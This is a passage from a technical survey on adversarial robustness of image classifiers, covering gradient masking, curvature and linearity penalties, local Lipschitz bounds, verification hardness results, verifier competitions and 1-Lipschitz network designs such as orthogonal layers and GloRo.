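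Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack has failed because it is faulty. One sign is that an attack that takes many steps does worse than one that takes a single step. Another is that an attacker who can see inside the network does worse than one who cannot. An attack is also suspect if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or if the classifier's accuracy stays above zero when there is no limit on the change to the input. Finding none of these signs proves little, and Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not catch every case.

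Later work made these checks more systematic. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines four different attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. The paper reports that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues for a metric that would detect it without a custom attack for each network. Such tools lower the measured accuracy under attack towards its true value, but cannot show that it has reached that value.

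### Training for a smooth loss

Adversarial training was one of the two defenses in which Athalye and colleagues found no masking. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their attack, with pixel changes of up to 0.031. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found that this training sharply reduces the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that an attacker tries to raise. Curvature is how quickly the loss's gradient changes as the input moves.

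Lower curvature also makes weak attacks more informative. Before adversarial training, a one-step attack with pixel changes of up to 4/255 left the CIFAR-10 network with 38.0% accuracy, while a 20-step attack left it with 0.2%. Testing with only the one-step attack would therefore have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. After extra training on attacked images, the two figures were much closer, at 61.0% and 56.9%.

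Curvature matters because the slope at the input may not last. Let g be the size of the loss gradient at the input, c the amount by which the loss can rise before the decision flips, and ν the largest curvature. If the loss is quadratic near the input, flipping the decision takes an ℓ2 change of at least

(√(g² + 2νc) − g) / ν.

With g = 1 and c = 1, the allowed change is 1 if the loss has no curvature, 1/2 if the curvature is 4, and 1/3 if it is 12. *On Extensions of CLEVER* proves a version for the lead that needs no quadratic assumption, but it requires the largest curvature anywhere in the ball. Weng and colleagues estimated this maximum by sampling, so the resulting score has the same weakness as the original.

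To turn this into a training method, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had to avoid a trap. The scores of a ReLU network are linear within each small region, so their exact curvature is zero at almost every point, however sharply the network bends from one region to the next. They therefore compared gradients a finite distance h apart and penalized

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss and z is a direction in which curvature tends to be high. On CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255, networks trained with this penalty, known as CURE, reached an attacked accuracy of 36.3% or 41.4%, depending on the design. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%.

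Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalized a quantity more closely tied to masking. For changes δ within the ball of radius ε, they define

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

γ is the largest gap between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at x predicts. When γ is small, an attacker can rely on the gradient, and this kind of masking cannot occur. Qin and colleagues found that γ was around 10 after adversarial training with attacks of one or two steps, and around 0.1 with four or more steps. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned to curve the loss so that those attacks failed, but stronger attacks still succeeded.

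The loss at x + δ differs from the loss at x by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. With the exact value of γ, this bound would limit how much any attack in the ball could raise the loss. Qin and colleagues search for the worst δ by following gradients, and the search may miss it, so their γ is again an underestimate. Their method adds both terms to the training loss as penalties.

They then tested several training methods on the same network design, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

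| Training method | No attack | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training does better under the weak attack, but the linearity penalty is three points ahead under the strongest. On ImageNet, the linearity penalty gave 47% accuracy on 1,000 test images attacked with changes of up to 4/255, and training was five times faster than adversarial training. Qin and colleagues reported the 47% as a record in 2019; a later section gives the current records. A penalty that smooths the loss at the points searched during training can improve a classifier considerably without providing any guarantee.

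### Flat in the weights, flat in the input

Researchers also call a network "flat" when its loss changes little as its weights change. Local smoothness instead concerns changes to the input while the weights stay fixed.

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained many networks and measured how flat the loss was around each one's weights, by how much the loss on attacked images rose when they perturbed those weights. They compared this with each network's robustness on new images and found a correlation of 0.85. Flatness helped to predict which networks would be more robust on average, but it does not give a radius within which any single image is safe from attack.

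Flatness of the loss with respect to the weights is related to flatness with respect to the input, because a layer multiplies its input by its weights, and a change in one can sometimes imitate a change in the other. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) measured flatness in the weights of a single layer and found adversarial examples in flat regions. Their later paper, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (2026), derives a formula for flatness in the penultimate layer and uses it to limit how much the loss can vary as the input changes. It concludes that flatness implies robustness locally but not globally. An attack can move the input out of the neighbourhood where the limit holds and into another flat region where the model is "confidently wrong", as Walter and colleagues put it.

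Such regions are to be expected with the usual training loss. With two classes, the loss's curvature with respect to the lead is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the true class. The curvature is 0.25 when the network is undecided (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 when it is almost certain, whether of the right answer (p = 0.99) or the wrong one (p = 0.01).

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes an attack that searches the input space for broad, flat peaks in the loss. It reports that the resulting images fool other networks more often than images from competing attacks.

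## Computing a guaranteed bound for one neighbourhood

A sound method has to cover every point in the ball, not just a sample. This is feasible for ReLU networks because each neuron is either on, when its input is positive, or off. Each on/off pattern gives the network a single slope, so the bound only has to cover the patterns that can occur inside the ball.

### A network small enough to work by hand

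Suppose the lead of the winning class over its only rival is

g(x) = 1 + ReLU(x₁) − 10·ReLU(x₂ − 2),

and the input is (1, 0), where the lead is 2. The calculation for the ℓ2 ball of radius 2 has three steps.

1. Bound each neuron's input over the ball. Here x₁ lies between −1 and 3, and x₂ − 2 lies between −4 and 0.
2. Sort the neurons into always on, always off and undecided. The first neuron is undecided and the second is always off.
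3. Bound the gradient over the remaining patterns. The gradient is (1, 0) if the first neuron is on and (0, 0) if it is off, so the slope is at most 1.

The lead divided by the slope is 2, which equals the radius of the ball, so the certified radius is 2. A global bound must also cover the case where both neurons are on. The gradient is then (1, −10), its length is √101, or about 10.05, and the certified radius falls to 0.20. It is smaller only because the global bound includes the second neuron, which is steep but cannot switch on inside the ball.

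The true distance to the decision boundary is 22/√101, about 2.19. The nearest boundary point is roughly (0.78, 2.18), just beyond the line where the second neuron switches on. The local bound is close to this distance, but a slightly larger ball would make it much weaker. At radius 2.1 the second neuron is undecided, so the slope bound returns to 10.05 and the quotient drops to 0.20.

In a deep network, the first step is approximate. The range of a neuron's input is computed from the ranges in the previous layer, and these ranges usually widen from layer to layer, so some neurons count as undecided even though no input in the ball would switch them. The third step is a bigger problem because 300 undecided neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰. Practical methods therefore bound the gradient over all the patterns at once instead of listing them.

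### Cheap bounds on the gradient

The gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices, with the rows of switched-off neurons set to zero. Fast-Lip, a 2018 method from Weng, Zhang and others who developed CLEVER, computes a range for every partial derivative, layer by layer. A neuron that is on throughout the neighbourhood passes its range along, one that is off throughout passes zero, and one that could be either passes anything between zero and its usual contribution. RecurJac (2019) computes these ranges recursively and makes them tighter. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes Fast-Lip as a special, weaker form of RecurJac.

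Using a separate range for each neuron ignores how the neurons depend on each other. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is simply x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. In a ball around zero, each neuron can be on or off, so each can contribute between 0 and 1 to the slope. Adding these ranges gives an upper bound of 2, even though no input turns both neurons on at once.

Huang and colleagues use a simpler method that is fast enough to run during training. They delete the rows and columns of the weight matrices that belong to always-off neurons, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting a row or column never increases a spectral norm, so the result is never larger than the ordinary product. In the worked example, this gives 1 instead of √101. But because the method still multiplies the layers' norms separately, the product could be far too large even if every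 neuron were always on or always off throughout the ball. The network would then be linear there, and one gradient calculation would give the exact slope.

If the goal is only to limit how far the output moves from its value at the centre of the ball, an undecided neuron need not count as fully on. Avant and Morgansen (2021) use this fact in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*. If a neuron's input is −3 at the centre and can reach 1 somewhere in the ball, its output rises by at most 1 while its input rises by 4, so its slope measured from the centre is at most 1/4. They applied the method to AlexNet and VGG-16, another large image network, and obtained bounds orders of magnitude tighter than the global product. That product is so loose for AlexNet that even a bound several orders of magnitude tighter can leave a very small certified radius.

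More recent methods replace fixed ranges with linear bounds. Shi and colleagues (2022) propagate such bounds through the calculation of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, for attacks measured in ℓ∞. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that this method can be combined with branch and bound, which divides a hard problem into easier cases.

### Semidefinite programs

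The bounds above treat layers or partial derivatives largely separately, whereas LipSDP (Fazlyab et al., 2019) considers all the layers together. For any two inputs to the network, let Δv be the change in a neuron's input and Δz the change in its output. A ReLU never amplifies a change or reverses its sign, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv, and Δz(Δv − Δz) is never negative.

For a network with one hidden layer and output weights W₂, LipSDP searches for a number L and non-negative weights λᵢ, one per neuron, such that

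‖W₂Δz‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≤ 0

for every Δx and Δz. In the real network the sum is never negative, so the inequality forces ‖W₂Δz‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, which makes L a valid slope bound. Finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard solvers handle reliably at moderate sizes.

The inequality above can give a much smaller bound than multiplying the layers' norms. In the earlier example, the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. With a ReLU step between the layers, multiplying the norms gives a bound of 100, but the inequality holds for L = 1, the true constant, when λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 100.

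LipSDP gives a global bound, which can be made local by narrowing the slope range of each neuron. A ReLU has a slope of 0 if it is off throughout the ball, 1 if it is on throughout the ball, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) added a test that can confirm that a local bound is exact. They found their programs intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first replaced the network with a smaller one that behaves identically near the input.

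ECLipsE-Gen-Local makes such bounds practical for deeper networks by splitting the single large semidefinite program into a sequence of small ones. At each layer, it bounds the slope from the network's input to each neuron, multiplies this bound by the radius of the ball to get the neuron's range, and uses that range to tighten the bounds on the slope of the neuron's activation function. It then passes a matrix summarizing the layers so far to the next step. Running time grows linearly with the number of layers. A variant with closed-form solutions avoids semidefinite programs and is almost instantaneous, but its bounds are looser.

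Xu and Sivaranjani tested this on a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. Multiplying the norms gave an upper bound of 3.07 × 10¹⁰ on the slope. The gradient at the centre of the ball had a length of 0.0015, which is a lower limit on the true slope, and the new bounds fell towards it as the ball shrank. The gains are much smaller for trained networks. On an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained to have small derivatives, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the radius obtained by multiplying norms. This improvement is useful, but the network is small and multiplying norms is the weakest baseline.

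### The exact slope

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis present LipMIP, the first program to compute this constant exactly. LipMIP gives each undecided neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1. Linear constraints tie these variables to the network's output and gradient, which rules out impossible patterns, such as both neurons being on in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A mixed-integer solver, which handles both whole-number and continuous variables, then finds the pattern with the steepest slope. It can stop early and still return a valid upper bound.

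Standard software can compute the wrong slope where a ReLU switches, so an exact calculation requires care at those points. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is again x, but the software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 and so computes the function's slope at zero as 2 instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the ordinary chain rule gives the right set of slopes for almost every choice of weights.

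They then used LipMIP to measure the error of other methods in two tests. The first measured it over ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1, for networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. The second measured it over the whole unit cube, for small networks trained on artificial data.

| Method | Result | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
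| LipMIP | Exact | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP with fractional variables | Upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Multiplied norms | Upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | 21 s | −37% | +28% |

Fast-Lip does well on the small balls, where it can determine whether many neurons are on or off, but badly on the whole cube. LipSDP does better on the cube than on the small balls. The digits test puts LipSDP at a disadvantage because it used a global version built for ℓ2. CLEVER underestimates the slope by 37%, which would make the lead divided by the slope 59% too large.

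Exact values also let Jordan and Dimakis check common beliefs about training. On an artificial dataset, penalizing large weights produced a larger Lipschitz constant than using no penalty, and adversarial training reduced the constant the most. Faster methods might not have revealed this, because their errors grew as training went on. But the digit networks had only 60 hidden neurons, and LipMIP's running time on them varied by about as much as its average. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers.

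### What the hardness results rule out

Better engineering probably cannot remove this limit for all networks. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their problem is to decide whether any input to a given network satisfies a set of linear conditions on the network's input and output. These conditions can describe an adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball. Proving that no such input exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false, no algorithm solves either problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

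Computing the slope is also hard. Virmaux and Scaman showed in 2018 that finding the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues extended this to every ℓp norm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

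Jordan and Dimakis proved a stronger limit for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio of order d^(1−c) for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. Any ratio that such an algorithm can guarantee must therefore grow almost in proportion to the size of the network.

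One might hope that real networks have some simple feature that avoids all this. Recent work has closed off several candidates:

- **Narrow layers.** *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification remains coNP-complete when no layer has more than four neurons.
- **A single input.** A deep network can fold the interval from 0 to 1 exponentially many times. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses this to show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every one-input network within a factor below 22/21.
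- **Convexity.** Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, study sums of ReLUs with no negative output weights. The ℓ2 constant of such a network is the length of the longest vector that one can make by adding some of its weight vectors. Deciding whether this length reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, both globally and on the unit ball.
- **Weights without special structure.** Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds a little random noise to every weight. Even so, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

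Some special cases are tractable. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for convex networks when both distances are measured in ℓ1. For a general network with few inputs and few layers, one can list all the linear regions. A network with n neurons per hidden layer, d inputs and h hidden layers has at most on the order of n^(hd) regions. With 100 neurons in one hidden layer and 10 inputs, this bound is about 10²⁰. Froese and colleagues show that, under the exponential time hypothesis, listing the regions is essentially the best possible strategy.

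These results are all worst-case, so they rule out a method that is fast and exact on every network. They do not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, as Soltanalian says of his own theorem. For example, if a ball is so small that every neuron stays either on or off throughout it, one gradient calculation gives the exact slope. The results also allow fast sound bounds, which already exist. They imply only that such bounds must be loose on some networks, so an engineer can choose or train a network on which they are tight.

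### Bounding the lead directly

A certificate only requires that the lead stay positive throughout the ball. The slope formula can prove this, but it is overly cautious because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path from the input to the boundary. In the worked example, the steep neuron is on only for the last part of that path. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower limit on the lead directly instead of using the slope.

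The simplest way to compute a bound is to use the range of each neuron's output. In a ball of radius R a little larger than 2, the first neuron's output is at least 0 and the second's is at most R − 2. The lead is therefore at least 1 − 10(R − 2), which is positive for R below 2.1. This crude calculation certifies a larger radius than the best slope bound did.

Linear relaxation improves on it by tracking how the outputs depend on the input. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is never above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and never below the line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. Replacing each undecided neuron with one of these lines produces a linear function that never exceeds the lead. The minimum of this function over an ℓ2 ball of radius R is its value at the centre minus R times the length of its gradient. In the example, with the best choice of α, this minimum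 stays positive up to about R = 2.106.

The remaining gap closes with a single split on the second neuron.

- If the neuron is off, the lead is 1 + ReLU(x₁), which is at least 1.
- If it is on, the lead is at least 21 + x₁ − 10x₂, because ReLU(x₁) is never below x₁. This linear function is 22 at the input, and its gradient has length √101, so it stays positive up to a distance of 22/√101.

Together the two cases certify every radius below the true distance.

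| Method | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
| Global slope | 0.20 |
| Local slope | 2 |
| Ranges of neuron outputs | 2.1 |
| Linear relaxation | 2.106 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 2.19 |

Verifiers for larger networks repeat this procedure, which is a form of branch and bound. Each split produces two smaller problems, and the verifier sets aside those it can already prove. It stops when it has proved them all, found an adversarial example or run out of time. In the worst case the number of problems doubles with every undecided neuron, so the hardness results apply here too. A good relaxation lets the verifier prove most of the problems early.

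Slope bounds are still useful because they give a radius immediately. A verifier returns only yes or no for one input and one radius, so finding the largest radius takes repeated runs. A slope bound for a large region also covers every input whose ball lies inside it.

### Verifiers in competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems and hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules under which a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. The penalty discourages unsound shortcuts, although rounding errors can still make borderline answers ambiguous.

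α,β-CROWN placed first among 13 tools in 2026. It propagates linear relaxations through the network on a graphics card and tunes the slopes of the lower lines, the α above, by gradient ascent. A second set of parameters, β, brings the constraints from each split into the same calculation. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out impossible combinations of neuron states. For smaller networks, it can switch to mixed-integer programming.

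The largest network in the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. The problems for VGG-16 range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, have 17 or 19 convolutional layers. The competition also includes vision transformers, but they are much smaller than those in ordinary use, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and are tested against changes of at most one brightness step.

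A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A huge network may have few undecided neurons when only one pixel can change, while a small transformer contains multiplications and other operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU. Scores in the competition are also not certified accuracies. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a basic linear relaxation could verify and those that a strong attack could break, so a tool's success rate on it is a poor estimate of its success rate on ordinary test images.

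### Training a network to be provable

Verification is hard in general but easy for some networks, so one remedy is to train a network that suits the verifier. Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018, uses the crudest of the direct methods because it needs the least computation. It replaces each input value with an interval and pushes the intervals through the network.

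A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns an interval's centre c into Wc + b and its half-width r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For example, if x and y can each vary by ±0.1, then 3x − 2y can vary by ±0.1 × (3 + 2) = ±0.5. A ReLU maps each of the interval's two end points separately. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

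Interval training applies the usual classification loss to the lowest score that the last layer's intervals allow for the true class and the highest they allow for every other class. The result is an upper bound on the loss under any attack in the ball. Interval training therefore minimizes an overestimate of the worst-case loss, while adversarial training minimizes an underestimate.

For an ordinary network, the overestimate is very large. Interval bounds don't account for two neurons depending on the same input, so x − x, which is always 0, gets an interval twice as wide as that of x. These excesses multiply through the layers. Training reduces them by shrinking the weights that widen the intervals and by pushing neurons' inputs below zero, since an always-off neuron has an output interval of width zero. A network trained this way has fewer undecided neurons, so a tighter verifier applied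 afterwards also has less work to do.

If training uses the full radius from the start, the network can collapse into a nearly constant classifier, so engineers usually begin with a tiny radius and increase it gradually. Huang and colleagues note that good results depend on suitable settings. They also mention CROWN-IBP, which quickly computes intervals on the way forward through the network and a tighter linear relaxation on the way back. Even when training succeeds, the restrictions on the network reduce accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs.

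The same idea works for slope bounds. Huang and colleagues gave each ReLU a learnable upper limit, so that a neuron can be constant at the top of its range as well as at zero, and penalised neurons that are not constant over the ball. This let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns from the weight matrices when computing the local slope. Interval training can also be a minor addition to other methods. The developers of one transformer in VNN-COMP trained it mainly on attacked images and added the interval loss with a weight of only 0.01.

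## Networks built with a bounded slope everywhere

A verifier must do a separate calculation for every input, even for a network trained to suit it. A 1-Lipschitz network avoids this because one ordinary pass gives the scores, and the margin between the top two, divided by √2, is a certified ℓ2 radius. But its slope bound is global, so it can be loose, and even a tight bound may reflect a steep place far from the input.

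A theorem in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) addresses the second problem. If a two-class network can certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε using local slopes, then some other function gives the same answers on those inputs and certifies them using only its global slope. This function assigns every point the class of its nearest certified input, and its score is the distance to the resulting boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The score has a slope of 1. Certified inputs from different classes must lie more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their balls of radius ε would share a point, so every certified input is more than ε from the boundary.

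The theorem covers only a finite set of inputs and does not guarantee that training will find such a function. But it shows that a global bound need not be a handicap, as long as engineers can compute it tightly.

### Why orthogonal matrices help

In the earlier example of two layers that undo each other, the true constant was 1, but multiplying the layers' constants gave a bound of 100. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm, 10, lowers the bound to 1 but also lowers the true constant to 0.01. The bound is therefore still 100 times too large, and the certified radii do not improve.

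An orthogonal matrix W, which satisfies WᵀW = I, rotates or reflects its input without changing its length. All its singular values are 1, so it stretches no direction more than another, and there is no direction of greatest stretch to misalign with the next layer's. A chain of orthogonal layers therefore has a slope of exactly 1 in every direction, equal to the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

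Most image networks use convolutions, which apply a small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. But a Fourier transform splits the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, and if each of these matrices is orthogonal, so is the convolution.

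### Penalties and parameterizations

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix:

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty is the same as a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step replaces every singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

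Every training step changes the weights, and only a few of these corrections are practical each time, so W ends up only nearly orthogonal. The small errors multiply across layers. If each of 32 layers stretches distances by a factor of 1.01, the whole network may stretch them by a factor of 1.37. A certificate for a Parseval network must therefore use the actual norms of its layers, not the penalty's target of 1.

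A parameterization makes the matrix orthogonal by construction. The optimizer adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the network uses a matrix W computed from θ by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Two common formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A:

- Cayley transform: W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹
- Matrix exponential: W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

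The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal. A similar calculation shows that the Cayley transform of A is orthogonal too. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), its Cayley transform has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. For the same A, exp(A) rotates by 29 degrees in the other direction.

These formulas add to the cost of every training step. For convolutions, the Cayley version also needs a Fourier transform and its inverse in each layer, even after training. The exponential version must cut off its infinite series, and Lai and colleagues warn that the resulting layer may not be 1-Lipschitz. Their own layer, BRO, uses

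W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. It needs no infinite series, and a narrow V saves time and memory. One such layer can only reflect, but two reflections can make a rotation.

Other constructions only guarantee a slope of at most 1. Almost-orthogonal layers rescale the columns of θ so that no singular value exceeds 1. Residual layers subtract a correction from their input, as in x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀReLU(θx + b), which is 1-Lipschitz for every θ and b.

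The choice of construction seems to matter less than the amount of work on it might suggest. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in nearly the same network, with the same loss and extra training data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, although some of the networks had fewer layers because of memory limits.

### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

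Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, do without θ and train the orthogonal matrix W directly. An ordinary gradient step adds a matrix to W, which usually destroys orthogonality. Their optimizer multiplies instead:

W_new = W exp(Δ),

where Δ is a small skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too.

Computing the full exponential at every step would be slow, but learning rates for large networks are around 10⁻³, so Δ is usually small. When its norm is below 0.05, the optimizer uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives I + Δ⁴/4, so the error is at most about 1.6 parts in a million. The optimizer adds one or two more terms for larger steps and computes the full exponential once the norm reaches 1.

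The errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the optimizer replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

### Spending a fixed slope budget

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its margins by scaling up its scores. If it assigns two images to different classes and they are a distance D apart, their margins add up to at most √2 D. Training therefore has to trade off the margins of different images against each other.

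Papers on these networks often report certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of this length could alter one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 values by one step each. Certifying this radius takes a margin of 0.2. But cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, converts scores into probabilities, and with two classes a margin of 0.2 gives the leading class a probability of only 55%. Designers therefore adjust the loss:

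ℓ(x, y) = t × cross-entropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y).

The term m·e_y subtracts an offset m from the score of the true class y, so that score must exceed the others by more than m to remain the highest. A typical offset is √2 ε, the margin needed to certify a target radius ε. The temperature t controls how quickly the loss flattens as the margin grows. With two classes, a lead of 0.2 beyond the offset gives the true class a probability of 98% at t = 0.05 but only 55% at t = 1, so at t = 1 increasing the margin still reduces the loss substantially. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs).

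### GloRo's extra class

The GloRo networks of Leino and colleagues have an additional class that means "uncertain". If j is the winning class and K_i is a bound on the slope of score i, the uncertain class has the score

max over i ≠ j of F_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)ε.

The network has an extra "uncertain" class. To score it, the network adds to each rival's score the most that rival could gain on the winner within a distance of ε, then takes the highest result. If the winner still scores higher, no input change of size ε or less can alter the answer. For example, suppose the winner scores 1.0, the runner-up scores 0.7, and both slope bounds equal 1, so the runner-up can gain at most 2ε. At ε = 0.1 the uncertain class scores 0.9, and the network gives its answer. At ε = 0.2 it scores 1.1, and the network abstains.

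"Uncertain" is never the correct label, so ordinary training penalizes the network both for wrong answers and for answers it cannot certify. The loss also pushes down the product of the layers' norms, so the network does not need orthogonal layers.

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, GloRo reached 58.4% certified accuracy, compared with 51.3% for BCP, an earlier method that trains with local slope bounds. On MNIST at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, GloRo reached 62.8% and BCP 47.9%. GloRo certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, while BCP took 5.8 seconds. A later section covers errors that other researchers found in GloRo's code.

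Leino and colleagues also tested how tight their global bound was by searching for the steepest slopes they could find. The steepest was 83% of the bound on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. So on MNIST and CIFAR-10, most of the looseness of the layer product was gone. On CIFAR-10 the global bound was 15.8, but the steepest slope they found near a test image averaged 3.7. A tight local bound might therefore enlarge a typical radius up to fourfold, though it would take longer to compute.

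### BRONet's annealed loss

Some losses simply reward larger margins without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity, because a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin. They support this with a lower bound on the average margin loss, which rises as the network's capacity falls. BRONet, a network built from their BRO layers, uses a loss that largely ignores images whose margins are already comfortable:

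−T(1 − p)^β log p.

Here p is the probability of the true class after applying an offset and a temperature T, as above. The new factor is (1 − p)^β. With β = 2, the factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but 0.01 when p = 0.9, so training concentrates on images with small margins.

On CIFAR-100, this annealed loss raised the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with plain cross-entropy. A loss that rewards margin without limit gave 0.275, and the radii varied more between images. On ImageNet, switching LiResNet, an earlier network, to the annealed loss raised its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing the layers and the pooling as well raised it to 37.6%.

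The annealed loss does not help at every radius. On CIFAR-10, it raised the larger BRONet's clean accuracy from 81.0% to 81.6% but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 43.0% to 42.5%. A plausible reason for the drop is that the loss no longer enlarges margins that are already large.

### The absolute value problem

Limiting every layer's slope can also prevent a network from computing some 1-Lipschitz functions, such as the absolute value |x|. An ordinary ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the final sum stretches them by another √2. Scaling each layer down to a slope of 1 leaves |x|/2, which halves the slope and the certified radius. No other choice of weights in a plain ReLU network avoids the problem. Cohen, Huster and Cohen (2019), in *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded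 Depth Neural Networks*, credit the proof to an earlier paper by Huster and colleagues.

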